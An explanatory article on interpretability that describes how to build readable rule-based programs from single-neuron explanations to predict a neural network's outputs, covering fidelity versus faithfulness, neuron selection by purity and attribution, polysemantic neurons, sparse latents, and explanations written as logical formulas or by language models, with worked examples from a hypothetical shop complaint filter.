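# Programs built from neuron explanations to predict what a neural network does

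## What a program built from neuron explanations is

A program built from neuron explanations is a short, readable procedure that predicts what a neural network will output. It uses descriptions of single neurons, the small computing units of the network. Each description gives the inputs that make one neuron active. A rule then combines the descriptions, for example by predicting a certain answer if neuron A or neuron B is active and neuron C is not. Researchers write these programs for networks that have already been trained. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, in *Symbols and Neurons*, a 2026 review of 273 studies, place such work under symbolic knowledge extraction, their term for methods that return a readable object (a rule set, a tree or a piece of code) whose predictions approximate those of an unchanged network. They count 79 studies in that group. The others build rules or symbols into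 the network itself, during training or in its design.

### Neurons, activations and outputs

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each containing many neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple function to the total. The resulting number is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons need explaining because a training algorithm sets the weights and biases, and nobody decides in advance what a given neuron will respond to.

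A program needs a threshold for each neuron because activations vary by degree, while logic uses only true and false. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a system that extracts logical rules from trained networks, counts a neuron as active on an input when its activation is at least its threshold. "Neuron 12 is active" is then a predicate, a statement about the input that is either true or false. The choice of threshold can differ greatly between networks. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) looked for logical labels for single neurons. In an image network, they set each neuron's threshold so that only 0.5% of image positions exceeded it. In a network for sentence pairs, they counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero.

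The last layer produces the output. In a classifier, this is one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. With two classes, a single score and a cut-off is enough. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each neuron has a separate activation for every token of the text, and the output is a probability for every possible next token. That is far too much for a short program to predict, so a program for a language model needs a narrower target, such as which of two words the model gives the higher probability of coming next.

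### A filter with three neurons

Take a filter that a shop uses to pick complaints out of its incoming messages. Its last hidden layer, the one just before the output, has three neurons. Neuron n1 is active when a message mentions a refund, n2 when the tone is angry, and n3 when the writer thanks the staff. Each is either on (1) or off (0). The network computes

score = 2·n1 + 2·n2 − 4·n3 − 1

and flags the message if the score is above 0. Three on/off neurons allow eight combinations.

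| n1 (refund) | n2 (anger) | n3 (thanks) | Score | Network flags? | (n1 OR n2) AND NOT n3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | no | false |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | true |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | true |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | yes | true |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −5 | no | false |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 | no | false |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 | no | false |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | no | false |

The formula in the last column matches the network in every row, which follows from the weights. Either n1 or n2 alone is enough to raise the score from −1 to 1. An active n3 subtracts 4, which is as much as n1 and n2 add together, so the −1 keeps the score below zero. Towell and Shavlik (1993) reasoned about real networks this way in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, searching for sets of incoming weights large enough to guarantee that a unit switches on. Their method assumes that every unit's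 activation is close to 0 or 1. The formula can fail when activations vary by degree.

In the filter, the neuron explanations are the phrases "mentions a refund", "angry tone" and "thanks the staff", and the predicates are the statements that n1, n2 and n3 are active. The aggregation, "(n1 OR n2) AND NOT n3", combines the predicates into the predicted output, flag or no flag. The same aggregation can be written as an OR of ANDs, known as disjunctive normal form, which gives "(n1 AND NOT n3) OR (n2 AND NOT n3)". It can also be written as a decision tree that checks n3 first and then n1 and n2. The weighted score is also an aggregation.

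A researcher can fill in the predicates in two ways. She can run the network and read off whether n1 is active. This tests only the combining rule, and the program cannot run without the network. Or she can give the explanation and the message to a simulator, a person or a language model that predicts from the words alone whether n1 will be active. The program can then run without the network, but any flaw in the explanations carries over to it. Suppose the explanation of n1 is "mentions a refund", but n1 in fact responds only to the word "refund". Given the message "Please reimburse me for the lamp", the simulator will predict that n1 is on. The program flags the message and the network does not, even though the formula is correct.

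### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

Suppose a staff member labels each of 100 messages as a complaint or not. If the program's verdict matches the label on 88 of them, its accuracy is 88%. If its verdict matches the filter's on 96, its fidelity is 96%, whatever the labels are. The filter misses the polite complaint "My parcel never arrived" because none of its three neurons is active, so a program with perfect fidelity would miss it too.

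The two measures can differ widely. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a simple linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's output but only 67% of the variation in the real costs. A linear formula fitted directly to the costs accounted for 78%, and the network for 87%, so the formula that closely matched the network lost the network's advantage over a linear formula.

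A single fidelity figure can also obscure where a program and the network disagree. On a task of finding boundaries in DNA sequences, the rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted agreed with the network on 93% of the training examples. They agreed on 95% of the examples the network got right, but on only 31% of those it got wrong. Agreement on the examples the network got wrong is the more useful figure for someone who wants a program to help find the network's mistakes.

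Faithfulness is about whether the program describes how the network produces its output. Suppose the filter has a fourth neuron, n4, which is active when the customer leaves a rating of four or five stars, but the score ignores it (its weight is 0). Suppose also that, among the 100 messages, the customers who thank the staff are exactly those who leave high ratings. The program "(n1 OR n2) AND NOT n4" then gives the same verdict on every message as the program with n3, so it has the same fidelity, but it describes a computation that the filter does not perform. Showing this requires an intervention, such as switching a neuron on by hand. Switching n4 on leaves the score unchanged, while switching n3 on lowers it by 4, a difference that can't be found by comparing the programs' verdicts on the 100 messages.

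In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people. They treat fidelity as one test of faithfulness, and point out that this test assumes two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The n4 program breaks that assumption on the shop's sample. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, lists the "proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems, meaning that a stand-in may match a model's behaviour without sharing its mechanism. Jacovi and Goldberg add that perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, because any explanation simpler than the model loses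 information, and they want faithfulness judged by degree, on particular tasks or kinds of input.

### What the programs are for

A list of neuron labels does not predict anything by itself. If the weight of n3 in the filter changes from −4 to −1, the three labels stay the same, but a message that mentions a refund, sounds angry and thanks the staff now scores 2, and the filter flags it. The difference appears only in the aggregation. In OpenAI's 2023 project *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote labels for all 307,200 neurons of the older GPT-2. The paper acknowledges that these labels describe how a neuron's behaviour depends on the text, but not its downstream effects. A neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences.

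One use of the complete program is auditing. The filter's formula shows that thanking the staff always cancels a complaint, so the shop will never flag "Thank you for your help so far, but I still want my refund". An auditor can tell this from the formula without having come across such a message.

People also want to predict what a network will do on inputs nobody has tried. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compares networks with simplified copies of them. The copies behaved much like the originals on familiar kinds of data but diverged from them on unfamiliar kinds, often performing worse. A program built from a few neurons is also a drastic simplification, so a high fidelity score on familiar messages is weak evidence that it will predict the network's behavior on unfamiliar ones.

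The program also shows which weight to edit if the shop decides that a refund request should always count as a complaint. Raising the weight of n1 from 2 to 6 turns the rule into "n1 OR (n2 AND NOT n3)", and the polite refund request now scores 6 − 4 − 1 = 1. In a real network, a neuron usually feeds many outputs, so such an edit can have side effects that a program for one output does not show.

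### Origins

Rule extraction began around 1990 with small networks. Towell and Shavlik built textbook rules about DNA into a network, trained it on examples and extracted improved rules from it. The number of subsets of a unit's weights grows exponentially with the number of weights, so instead of searching them all, they grouped similar weights and wrote rules of the form "if M of these N conditions hold". Their units took their names from the textbook rules, and they assumed that training left those meanings largely intact. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), ignored the individual units. Their algorithm, TREPAN, generates artificial inputs, has the network classify them and grows a decision tree from the results, with at least 1,000 examples behind every split and at most 15 splits in the tree. The networks had a single hidden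 layer of no more than 40 units. On four tasks, the trees agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples. For heart disease, the tree was 81.8% accurate, against 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for a tree that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, worked on if-then rules in the same period. Craven and Shavlik credited his method with checking whether a rule is consistent with a network, but not with finding concise rule sets. The overview *Understanding the data* compares such methods partly by their "translucency", meaning whether they analyse individual nodes. TREPAN does not, so its trees don't show what any neuron does.

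Neurons in deep networks don't come with names, so researchers began to generate names automatically. Mu and Andreas searched for logical combinations of human concepts that match a neuron's activity. OpenAI had GPT-4 write a phrase to explain each neuron and then simulate the neuron from that phrase. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, the phrase's score was how well the simulated activations matched the real ones. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons got an explanation that scored 0.8 or more. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the top 0.6% of explanations and found a precision of 0.64, so roughly a third of the activations they predicted did not occur. Researchers also continued to extract rules from networks. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) turns whole networks into logic programs, but the programs grow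 in proportion to the network, which makes them hard to check by eye. Geng and colleagues tried to combine rule extraction with neuron explanations. They pick the neurons that best separate a class from the others, learn a rule over them, and then look for the input features behind each predicate in the rule. For text, they mask keywords and check whether the predicate switches off. On four small benchmarks, their rules agreed with the network on 90% to 93% of inputs. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) applies a related idea to attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. It explains each head with a piece of code that can replace the head in the running model.

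## Choosing the neurons that go into the program

The shop's filter had only three neurons that mattered, and all three went into its program. A real network has thousands or hundreds of thousands of neurons, so someone has to choose a few for the program. That choice limits what the program can predict, because its rules can't make up for a missing neuron.

### Layer, unit, number and output

The choice of layer matters because neurons at different depths separate the classes to different degrees. Geng and colleagues extracted rules from each layer of a six-layer model that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Accuracy was 39% for rules over the first layer's neurons and 81% for rules over the last layer's, the same as the model.

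The layer nearest the output isn't always best, though. *CASE* (2025), a paper on highlighting the image regions behind a classification, compared two late layers of an image network called DenseNet. In the layer next to the classifier, nearly all channels were active whatever the class. Only a few were active in the last convolutional layer, but they differed between classes.

In language models, early layers mostly detect things in the text and late layers mostly shape the answer. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 sparse latents per layer from two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, many latents were active on the words their weights pointed to, but amplifying them barely changed the model's next word. In the last third, amplifying a latent changed the next word, but the words it promoted were no longer the ones that activated it.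 Few latents scored high on both measures. This is a problem for a program, which needs units that a person can describe from the input and that also affect the output. One way around it is to draw neurons from several layers.

The kind of unit depends on the network. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters called kernels across an image, the natural unit is the kernel. Each kernel gives an activation at every position, so the program's author has to reduce these to one number, such as the average, before applying a threshold. In a language model, most neurons are in the feed-forward layers, also called MLPs. Such a layer expands its input into thousands of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, and mixes the results into a shorter output vector. In many recent models a neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, with different inputs producing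 each sign. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore counts each neuron as two units, so a program would need two predicates for it.

Adding neurons makes a program longer but not always better. Geng and colleagues found that five neurons per class were often enough, and that adding more lowered accuracy in the first two layers because the extra neurons were noisier. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) chose which neurons of a radar-image model to correct when noise degrades its output. They tried sets of 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 neurons and kept the smallest set that achieved more than half the effect of correcting the whole layer. They then tested the chosen set of 64 neurons on new images.

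A program can use one list of neurons for all outputs or a separate list for each class. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) describes a shared list for each layer. The procedure drops neurons whose activation hardly varies, keeps the 100 that correlate most strongly with the network's confidence, and then takes the 50 of these that vary most. This takes little compute, but it can select neurons that track confidence equally on every class, which don't help a program tell the classes apart. Geng and colleagues instead find the class that each neuron separates best and make a ranking for each class.

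### Ranking by class selectivity

A selective neuron is active on inputs of one class and quiet on the others. Geng and colleagues measure this with a score they call purity, which they compute for a threshold t:

purity(t) = (share of the class's inputs with activation ≥ t) + (share of all other inputs with activation < t)

The search tries each possible threshold and keeps the one with the highest purity, which the predicate then uses. A neuron that perfectly separates the class from other inputs scores 2. A threshold below every activation scores 1 because every input passes, so the best threshold never scores less than 1. In the tweet model, average purity rose from 1.1 in the first layer to 1.8 in the last.

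Suppose the shop trains a larger filter whose neurons activate to varying degrees, and records the activations of three neurons on nine messages. Since a program is meant to reproduce the network, it makes sense to group the messages by how the filter classified them, not by their true labels.

| Neuron | Activations on 4 flagged messages | Activations on 5 other messages | Best threshold | Purity |
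|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.7 | 3/4 + 5/5 = 1.75 |
| B | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.4 | 4/4 + 4/5 = 1.80 |
| C | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.9 | 1/4 + 5/5 = 1.25 |

Lowering A's threshold to 0.2 would catch the fourth flagged message but also let in two unflagged ones, for a purity of 4/4 + 3/5 = 1.60. Neuron C still gets 1.25 despite having no visible relation to the verdict, because in a small sample the search can find a threshold that fits by chance. Checking the purity again on messages the search didn't use helps catch such cases.

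Other selectivity scores can rank the same neurons differently. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses average precision, which needs no threshold. It sorts the inputs from highest to lowest activation, computes the share of inputs so far that belong to the class at each input of the class, and averages these shares. Neuron A gets 0.92 and neuron B gets 0.68, because B's highest activation is on a message the filter did not flag. Purity counts that message as one error out of five, however high the activation. Purity seems the better guide for a program, since a predicate only tests whether the activation is above the threshold, and an AND NOT with another neuron may exclude the occasional unflagged message.

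Both scores measure each neuron separately. If ten neurons respond to the word "refund", all ten may get the highest scores, but the program gains little from including more than one of them.

### Ranking by attribution

A neuron can be selective without affecting the output, as with n4 (a high rating) in the small filter. Attribution detects such neurons because it estimates how much each neuron contributes to a particular output.

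The direct way to measure a contribution is activation patching. A researcher picks an input and a contrasting input, for example an angry refund request and a thank-you note with a five-star rating. She runs the network on the request, but gives one neuron the activation it has on the thank-you note, and records how far the score moves. Doing this for every neuron takes one run each. Attribution patching estimates all the contributions together:

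contribution = (activation on the input − activation on the contrasting input) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the score rises as the neuron's activation rises. One backward pass through the network, as in training, gives the gradients of all the neurons.

The filter gives the refund request a score of 3 and the thank-you note a score of −5. The gradients are the weights, 2, 2, −4 and 0. So n1 and n2 each contribute (1 − 0) × 2 = 2, n3 contributes (0 − 1) × (−4) = 4, and n4 contributes (0 − 1) × 0 = 0. The contributions add up to 8, the difference between the two scores. The largest comes from n3, which is inactive on the request.

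The sum is exact because the filter's score is a weighted sum. In a deep network, the gradient at one point can be a very bad guide to the effect of a large change in an activation. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared gradient estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which a model has to work out who receives an object. For the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006, so the estimates were useless. Their method, RelP, freezes the nonlinear parts of the network (attention weights, normalisation, the scaling inside each neuron) at their values on that input, so that the rest behaves much more like a weighted sum. This raised the correlation to 0.956. An older remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations, which takes a backward pass for each point.

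### How many neurons a language model uses

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that, for some narrow tasks, the neurons behind a language model's behaviour are few enough to list. Researchers had widely assumed that models spread each behaviour over too many neurons for that. The paper uses "circuit" to mean the part of a network that produces one behaviour.

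Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with more than 450,000 feed-forward neurons. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the researchers measured this preference as the gap between the model's scores for the two verbs. They ranked neurons by attribution on 300 sentence pairs that differ in grammatical number, and kept the highest-ranked ones. On 40 new pairs, they set all the remaining neurons to their average activations and measured how much of the preference remained. They also set only the chosen neurons to their averages to see whether the preference disappeared.

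With RelP, about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, and about 100 were enough to control the behaviour. These counts treat one neuron at two tokens as two. Sparse latents did no better at equal size. They had kept a small lead with integrated gradients, so part of the earlier evidence against neurons came from a weakness in the ranking method. Another part came from the choice of unit. Many earlier comparisons had used the numbers in the MLP's output vector, after the mixing step, and circuits built from those were about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues suggest that single neurons tend to take on their own roles because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

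This is encouraging for neuron selection, but a circuit retains much more of the model than a program does. The chosen neurons keep their exact activations and the rest of the model still runs, whereas a program has only yes-or-no predicates and a rule. Two hundred predicates would also be too many to read, and Arora and colleagues list the size of their circuits as a limitation.

The researchers' second example is a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Attribution picked out 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the model. The researchers selected 23 by hand that had especially meaningful descriptions, sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and scaled each group's activations up or down. Scaling five of the groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, suppressing "Texas" produced capitals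 of other states. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer, although its descriptions were as readable as the rest.

### Polysemantic neurons and sparse latents

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples from the image classifier ResNet50. One neuron responds strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Barez and colleagues attribute polysemanticity to limits on what a network can represent and to superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons.

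A neuron that is active for both lipstick and boars can cause errors in a program in two ways. If the explanation mentions only lipstick, a simulator will predict that the neuron is off for every boar. If the explanation mentions both, the simulator will predict the neuron's activity correctly, but the rule "if this neuron is active, answer lipstick" will give the wrong answer for boars. The program then needs a second neuron to rule out animals, and each extra predicate makes the program longer and adds its own errors.

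A high threshold helps, though the predicate then misses the weaker cases. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to tell apart from other neurons' as those of a transcoder's latents, while its weaker activations were more mixed. Another option is to split the explanation, as Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) do in *NeuronScope*. They sort a neuron's activations into separate meanings and refine a description of each, which predicts the activations better than a single description written in one go.

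The more drastic option is to replace the neurons with sparse latents. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much larger set of units, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. A transcoder learns to predict the layer's output from its input. Because there are many more latents than neurons, each can stand for something narrower. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units whose strongest activation fell on a given two-word phrase. They found such a latent for 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, and such a neuron for almost none.

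The gain is small over a wider range of concepts. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, had a language model summarise when each unit is active and then predict its activity on new text from the summary. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder latents scored 0.78, transcoder latents 0.79 and raw neurons 0.71. Keeping only the 10 most active neurons on each token raised the neurons' score to 0.77. A network with random weights scored 0.68, so a large part of any unit's score is weak evidence that the unit means anything.

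The drawback of latents is that they only approximate the network. In the same layer, the autoencoder reproduced 70% of the variation in the original activations and the transcoder 64%. A program built from latents leaves out whatever they fail to capture. Many latents may also not reflect anything definite in the network. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the same transcoder twice from different random starting points, with a million latents each time, and only about 22,000 appeared in both. In the narrower transcoders, most of the recurring latents were near copies of single neurons. These copies also accounted for nearly all of the match between the transcoder's local computation and the real layer's. For a late layer, it therefore seems sensible to start with raw neurons with high thresholds and add latents only for outputs that depend on a particular phrase or another narrow concept.

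### How a wrong choice shows

Language models also have units that are selective but matter little to the output. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a small sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 small, again using sentences where the model has to name the recipient of an object. Some latents were strongly active when a particular name was the right answer and nearly inactive when it was the distractor. With 15 of these latents removed together, the model was still right on 98% of the prompts. Among the ten most selective latents, the ones with the most extreme selectivity mattered least. Removing the "Sid" latent, which was 321 times more active in one role than in the other, lowered the score by only 0.34, while removing the "Jane" latent, with a ratio of 19, lowered it by 1.16. This is a small study of one task, and Munigety thinks the model has other routes to the answer, so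 a small drop does not prove that a latent is unused.

Singh and Krishna found a similar mismatch in their radar model. They identified 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, the grainy noise of radar images. Giving these neurons the activations they have on a clean image made the model's reconstruction slightly worse. Doing the same with 64 neurons chosen by attribution recovered 44.1% of the quality lost to the noise, while random sets of 64 recovered between 0.2% and 5.1%.

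Selectivity is still some guide to which neurons matter. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), switching off 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz in an audio model affected classification more than switching off random neurons. Older work on image networks, reviewed in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), found a weak correlation, about 0.22 in magnitude, between a neuron's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy that removing it causes for any class. Some highly selective neurons were critical to a class, but many were unimportant. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment that discouraged selectivity during training and found that networks can work without it. Selectivity is therefore a reasonable way to choose candidates, but which ones stay in the program should depend on attribution followed by a real intervention.

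Leaving out an important neuron produces a different symptom, which is visible without any intervention. Suppose the shop's program has n1 and n2 but lacks n3. A refund request and a refund request with thanks then have the same predicate values, since n1 is active and n2 is inactive in both. The filter flags only the first, so any rule the author writes will be wrong on one of them. If all eight combinations in the filter's table are equally common, the best possible rule over n1 and n2 agrees with the filter on five of the eight. Before working on the rule, it therefore helps to look for inputs that have the same predicate values but get different outputs from the network. If there are many, the program needs another neuron or a better threshold.

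## Explaining when each neuron fires

After choosing the neurons and their thresholds, an author needs to explain which inputs push each neuron over its threshold. Researchers generate these explanations automatically, mainly as logical formulas over concepts that people have labelled in a dataset or as sentences that a language model writes after reading examples.

### Formulas over labelled concepts

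Mu and Andreas start from a probing dataset, a collection of inputs with labels for the concepts in each. They look for the formula that is true on the inputs where the neuron is active and false on the others. They measure the match by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (inputs where the neuron is active and the formula is true) / (inputs where the neuron is active, the formula is true, or both)

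Suppose the shop labels ten messages for three concepts and compares the labels with neuron D of its larger filter.

| Message | D active? | refund | broken item | thanks | (refund OR broken) AND NOT thanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | no | true |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | no | true |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no | true |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no | false |
| 5 | no | yes | no | yes | false |
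| 6 | no | no | yes | no | true |
| 7 | no | no | no | yes | false |
| 8–10 | no | no | no | no | false |

The concept "refund" is true on messages 1, 2 and 5. Neuron D is active on two of these, and on five messages the neuron is active, the concept is true, or both, so the IoU is 2/5 = 0.40. The IoU is 3/6 = 0.50 for "refund OR broken" and 3/5 = 0.60 for the formula in the last column. Messages 8 to 10 don't affect any of these scores.

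With more than a thousand concepts, there are too many formulas to try them all. Mu and Andreas use beam search, which scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with one more concept through AND, OR or NOT, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this up to a maximum length. In the shop's example, "refund OR broken" and "refund AND NOT thanks" tie at 0.50 after the second step, and extending either one can produce a formula that scores 0.60.

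Their image network was a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, and they explained the 512 units of its last convolutional layer with 1,105 concepts. The mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. One unit's single-concept label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula covered many kinds of sports field but excluded football fields, and had an IoU of 0.17. They also inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% to at least some unrelated ones.

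In 28 of the 88 meaningful units, the concepts shared a visual feature that the dataset had no label for. For example, the unit described as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails. A program using this formula as a predicate would wrongly predict that the unit is inactive on a picture of a railed gate.

An IoU of 0.099 is low even for the best available formula, but it is measured over image positions, whereas a program usually needs only one yes or no per image. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) gives figures for whole images, using three-concept formulas for a similar network. On average, the neuron was active on the matching region in 53% of the images that fit its formula. The formula matched an active region in only 14% of the images where the neuron was active anywhere. Used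 as predicates, such formulas would miss most of the neuron's activity.

Mu and Andreas also explained neurons in a network that takes two sentences and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. The concepts they used were common words and parts of speech in either sentence, and the degree of word overlap between the two. Many neurons followed crude rules. One was active mainly when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not, and it pushed the network towards "contradiction". Another was active when the sentences shared most of their words, and it pushed the network towards "follows".

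In the image network, neurons whose explanations had a higher IoU tended to have higher accuracy on the inputs where they were active (a correlation of 0.31). In the sentence network, accuracy tended to be lower (−0.60), since a neuron that a short rule describes well is probably relying on a shortcut. Such neurons are still worth including in a program, because a readable shortcut is among the most useful things an auditor can find.

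A high IoU can also be uninformative. Of the four sentence neurons that Mu and Andreas show in detail, the one with the highest IoU, 0.586, is one they call unclear. Its formula requires that the first sentence contain a noun and that the second contain none of three particular words, which must be true of almost every pair. A formula that is always true has an IoU equal to the share of inputs on which the neuron is active, so the score probably reflects a neuron that is active more than half the time. Subtracting this baseline, or at least checking it, would make comparisons of IoU across neurons more informative.

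### Activation ranges, optimal search and new vocabularies

A formula fitted to the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations doesn't describe the rest, so La Rosa and colleagues group its non-zero activations into five ranges and search for a formula for each. In the lowest range, 93% of neurons got an uninformative formula such as "black OR blue OR grey". The search returned the same sort of formula for untrained networks, so it seems to do this when activations follow no concept. Formulas for the lowest range had the highest mean IoU, 0.27 against 0.09 in the top range, because they cover so much of every image.

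In the second range, 37% of the formulas were of this kind, and in the top three almost none were. A program's author should therefore be wary of a low threshold, even one that separates the classes well, because it may have no explanation. Formulas tended to be more specific in higher ranges, but the concepts were often unrelated from one range to the next. Across all five ranges, La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of neurons polysemantic, though they warn that this is subjective.

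Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it discards combinations that look poor early on. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents a search that always finds the best formula. For every unfinished formula, it calculates the highest IoU that any extension could reach, and drops the formula if another is already certain to do better. On a dataset of 1,198 overlapping concepts, this took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as the original beam search. Checking every formula would take an estimated 400 million hours.

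Beam search did not return the optimal formula for 9% of neurons in one network, 23% in another and 39% in a third. The optimal formulas scored only slightly higher, for example 0.077 instead of 0.073 in the first network. But even formulas with the same score can lead a program to different predictions. For one neuron, beam search gave "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" and the optimal search gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". Their scores are identical because no image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, but they make opposite predictions on a new image that does.

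These explanations depend on labels, which are expensive and cover only the concepts that somebody thought of. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaced the human labels with those of a segmentation model, which marks the regions of an image that match any words the user supplies. For the strongest activations in a scene classifier, the mean IoU was 0.079, against 0.070 with human labels. The segmentation model can also label new images, for example by detecting whether they contain a flower, so that a program of formulas can run on them.

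### Sentences written by a language model

Formulas can only use concepts on a list, but OpenAI's 2023 project needed no list. GPT-4 wrote the explanations, then simulated the neurons from them by predicting the activation on each token of a text. Each explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Scores were lower for larger models. Scores improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them, but human explanations were still better.

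Predicting a neuron's activation on every token takes a lot of compute, which limits how many texts each explanation can be tested on. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) reduces the compute by asking simpler questions. Its pipeline collects the activations of sparse latents over 10 million tokens. For each latent, Llama 3.1 70B reads 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent is active and writes an explanation, which costs about $200 per million latents. A second model call then scores the explanation. In detection scoring, the model reads the explanation and some passages and decides which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places.

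Comparing the two scores helps show what is wrong with an explanation. An explanation that names the right word but not the context in which it matters can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Which score to use for a program depends on the predicate. Detection fits a predicate about a whole message, such as "n1 is active somewhere in this complaint", while fuzzing is closer to a predicate about a particular token.

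Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation should work as a classifier that separates active from inactive contexts, which is how a program uses it. They also found latents that are hard to explain this way. One had an easily described effect, making the model produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activated it had no simple description. Its explanation had a detection score of only 0.6.

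Liu and colleagues write a separate description for each meaning of a polysemantic neuron. They ask GPT-4o for a broad description based on texts with high activations, break it into single conditions, group the conditions by meaning, and refine one description per group. Refinement takes up to five rounds, and in each round they keep the best of eight candidates, as scored with a simulator. They found about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and two or three in two smaller models. Refinement raised the average correlation between simulated and real activations by 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66 depending on the model and layer.

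Programs can naturally combine several descriptions of a neuron with OR, but the result is at least as broad as the broadest description. For one Llama neuron, Liu and colleagues list three descriptions: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a particular institution or event, and the names of any populated places worldwide. Joined by OR, the first two add almost nothing to the third. An older method gave the same neuron a much narrower description, certain US university towns. Liu and colleagues score their descriptions on texts with high activations, so the scores give little evidence of how often "any populated place" would wrongly predict that the neuron fires in ordinary text.

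For image networks, researchers can test an explanation by generating new images that fit it. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) groups the image patches that activate a neuron most, matches each group to concepts from a list, and uses an image generator to make pictures of each concept. If the pictures do not activate the neuron, the method rejects the concept. The images that most activated one neuron had suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards", but generated pictures of the coat activated it 98% of the time and pictures of the beards 26%. Across a layer of ResNet-50, the method's concepts activated the neurons in 86% of generated pictures, against 58% for the best earlier method. The test is good at rejecting concepts wrongly attributed to a neuron, but it cannot find other concepts that activate the neuron if no pictures of them are generated.

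### Turning an explanation into a predicate

A predicate must return yes or no for every new input, so the explanation should describe the same activations that fall above the neuron's threshold. If the program counts n1 as active above 0.3 but the explanation comes from messages where n1 was above 0.9, the simulator will miss the weaker cases even if the explanation is accurate for the stronger ones.

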